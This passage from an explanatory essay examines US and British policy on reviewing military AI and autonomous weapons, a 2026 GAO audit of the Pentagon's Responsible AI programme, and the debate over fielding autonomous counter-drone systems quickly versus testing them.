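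An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The people best placed to judge whether a retrained model has changed "substantially" are those whose schedule a new review would disrupt. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

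Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and called for national law and an international treaty. Its complaint about secrecy is fair. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That could mean developers were avoiding risky designs, or that the exemptions covered nearly everything they wanted to build.

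A White House memorandum ordered the directive to be reviewed and updated within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Because that article was published in July, the 90 days must have ended by late October. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, but the Pentagon could replace it at short notice.

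### The British approach

Britain's counterpart to the American directive is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence issued its main part in November 2024. The two documents differ most in scope, since the American directive concentrates on weapons, a few of which must go to senior officials for review, while JSP 936 covers AI across British defence, including software that only advises. Under JSP 936, defence organisations must name senior officers responsible for AI and are asked to manage its risks from planning through to use.

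A British equivalent of Maven would therefore fall within the policy even though it does not fire weapons, which seems appropriate after Minab. But because the policy covers everything from payroll software to missiles, it has to leave much to each organisation's judgement. Both documents are internal policy, not law. Neither guarantees good evidence unless the people applying it have the time and expertise to reject a weak case.

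### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report examines how the Pentagon carries out its promises on "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 pieces of work. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

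GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, among them tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR, gives the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
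- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The six identified risks show that those teams at least looked for risks, so they are not a bad sign in themselves. The other four projects may be safer, or they may have had less scrutiny. The answers on monitoring are more worrying. After an update or a move to new terrain, monitoring may be the only way to find out that old test results no longer apply.

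The ten projects are too few to represent all 378 uses of AI, and GAO chose them from selected parts of the Pentagon. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably have no monitoring plan yet. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

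Czyz also explained that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal instruction. The rule is stricter for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" the 2022 plan that sets out the tenets. If any of the four projects with unaligned requirements was a weapon, its requirements also fell short of the directive.

The evidence on staffing is firmer because it comes from records instead of a survey. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division overseeing Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. In April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete. The council where different parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025,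 and officials from four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. The division's three staff could not test 378 systems, and the services are supposed to do most of that work, but the division is also meant to spread the expertise that the surveyed officials said they needed.

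### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon is trying to field such systems faster while this work remains unfinished. Its January 2026 AI strategy, as GAO summarises it, calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, sets new timelines and measures new tools by their effect on the mission. It also calls for AI models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

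On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned new buying process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

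A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how approval could be sped up for a post like the depot's. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse relevant test data, and explain any refusal in writing, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that what appears to be the same document was reissued in November.

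Much of this is reasonable. Twenty bases that buy the same turret do not need twenty identical reviews, and a base is exposed to attack while it waits for approval. If the turrets would stop four deadly attacks a month, a six-month delay lets 24 attacks through. But only refusals need a written explanation, which makes approval easier for a busy official. The rule on repeat reviews also requires someone to decide whether a change creates new risk before any review that might find it. Much will depend on whether a retrained classifier counts as a new configuration and so needs another review.

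Supporters of speed also have a good argument that fielding the system early would provide evidence no test range can match. If 100 posts each saw 50 harmless objects a day, together they would see 30,000 in six days, in real weather, with real crews and perhaps a real enemy.

Critics reply that an army then learns about failures when they harm its own forces or others. If the true rate of wrongful shots were one in 1,000, there would be about 30 in those six days. Even at one in 10,000, the 100 posts would fire wrongly about once every two days. Many of these shots would hit birds, but some might hit the neighbouring unit's blood deliveries or a civilian aircraft.

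Field use also yields evidence only if someone records what each object really was and passes on the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an earlier audit of how agencies buy AI, found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including those about testing requirements, because its policies did not require it to. That finding, together with the three officials who did not know about monitoring, weakens the case for learning in the field more than any general worry about AI does. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

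Who judges the results also matters. According to National Law Review, a single task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers alongside users should make trials more realistic, but the testers would then work under a commander who would miss a deadline if a system failed.

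The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. The Pentagon set up Responsible AI partly to speed adoption, reasoning that soldiers use tools they trust, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". An army can also get much of the field evidence without wrongful shots. It can install the posts, run the classifier and rules on live traffic with the turrets disconnected, and have crews record what they would have approved while the depots rely on their existing defences. The crews will know that nothing will fire, so their decisions will be a poorer guide than the software's. But 100 disconnected posts would still observe 30,000 harmless objects in six days, and engineers could fix the worst faults before connecting any turrets.
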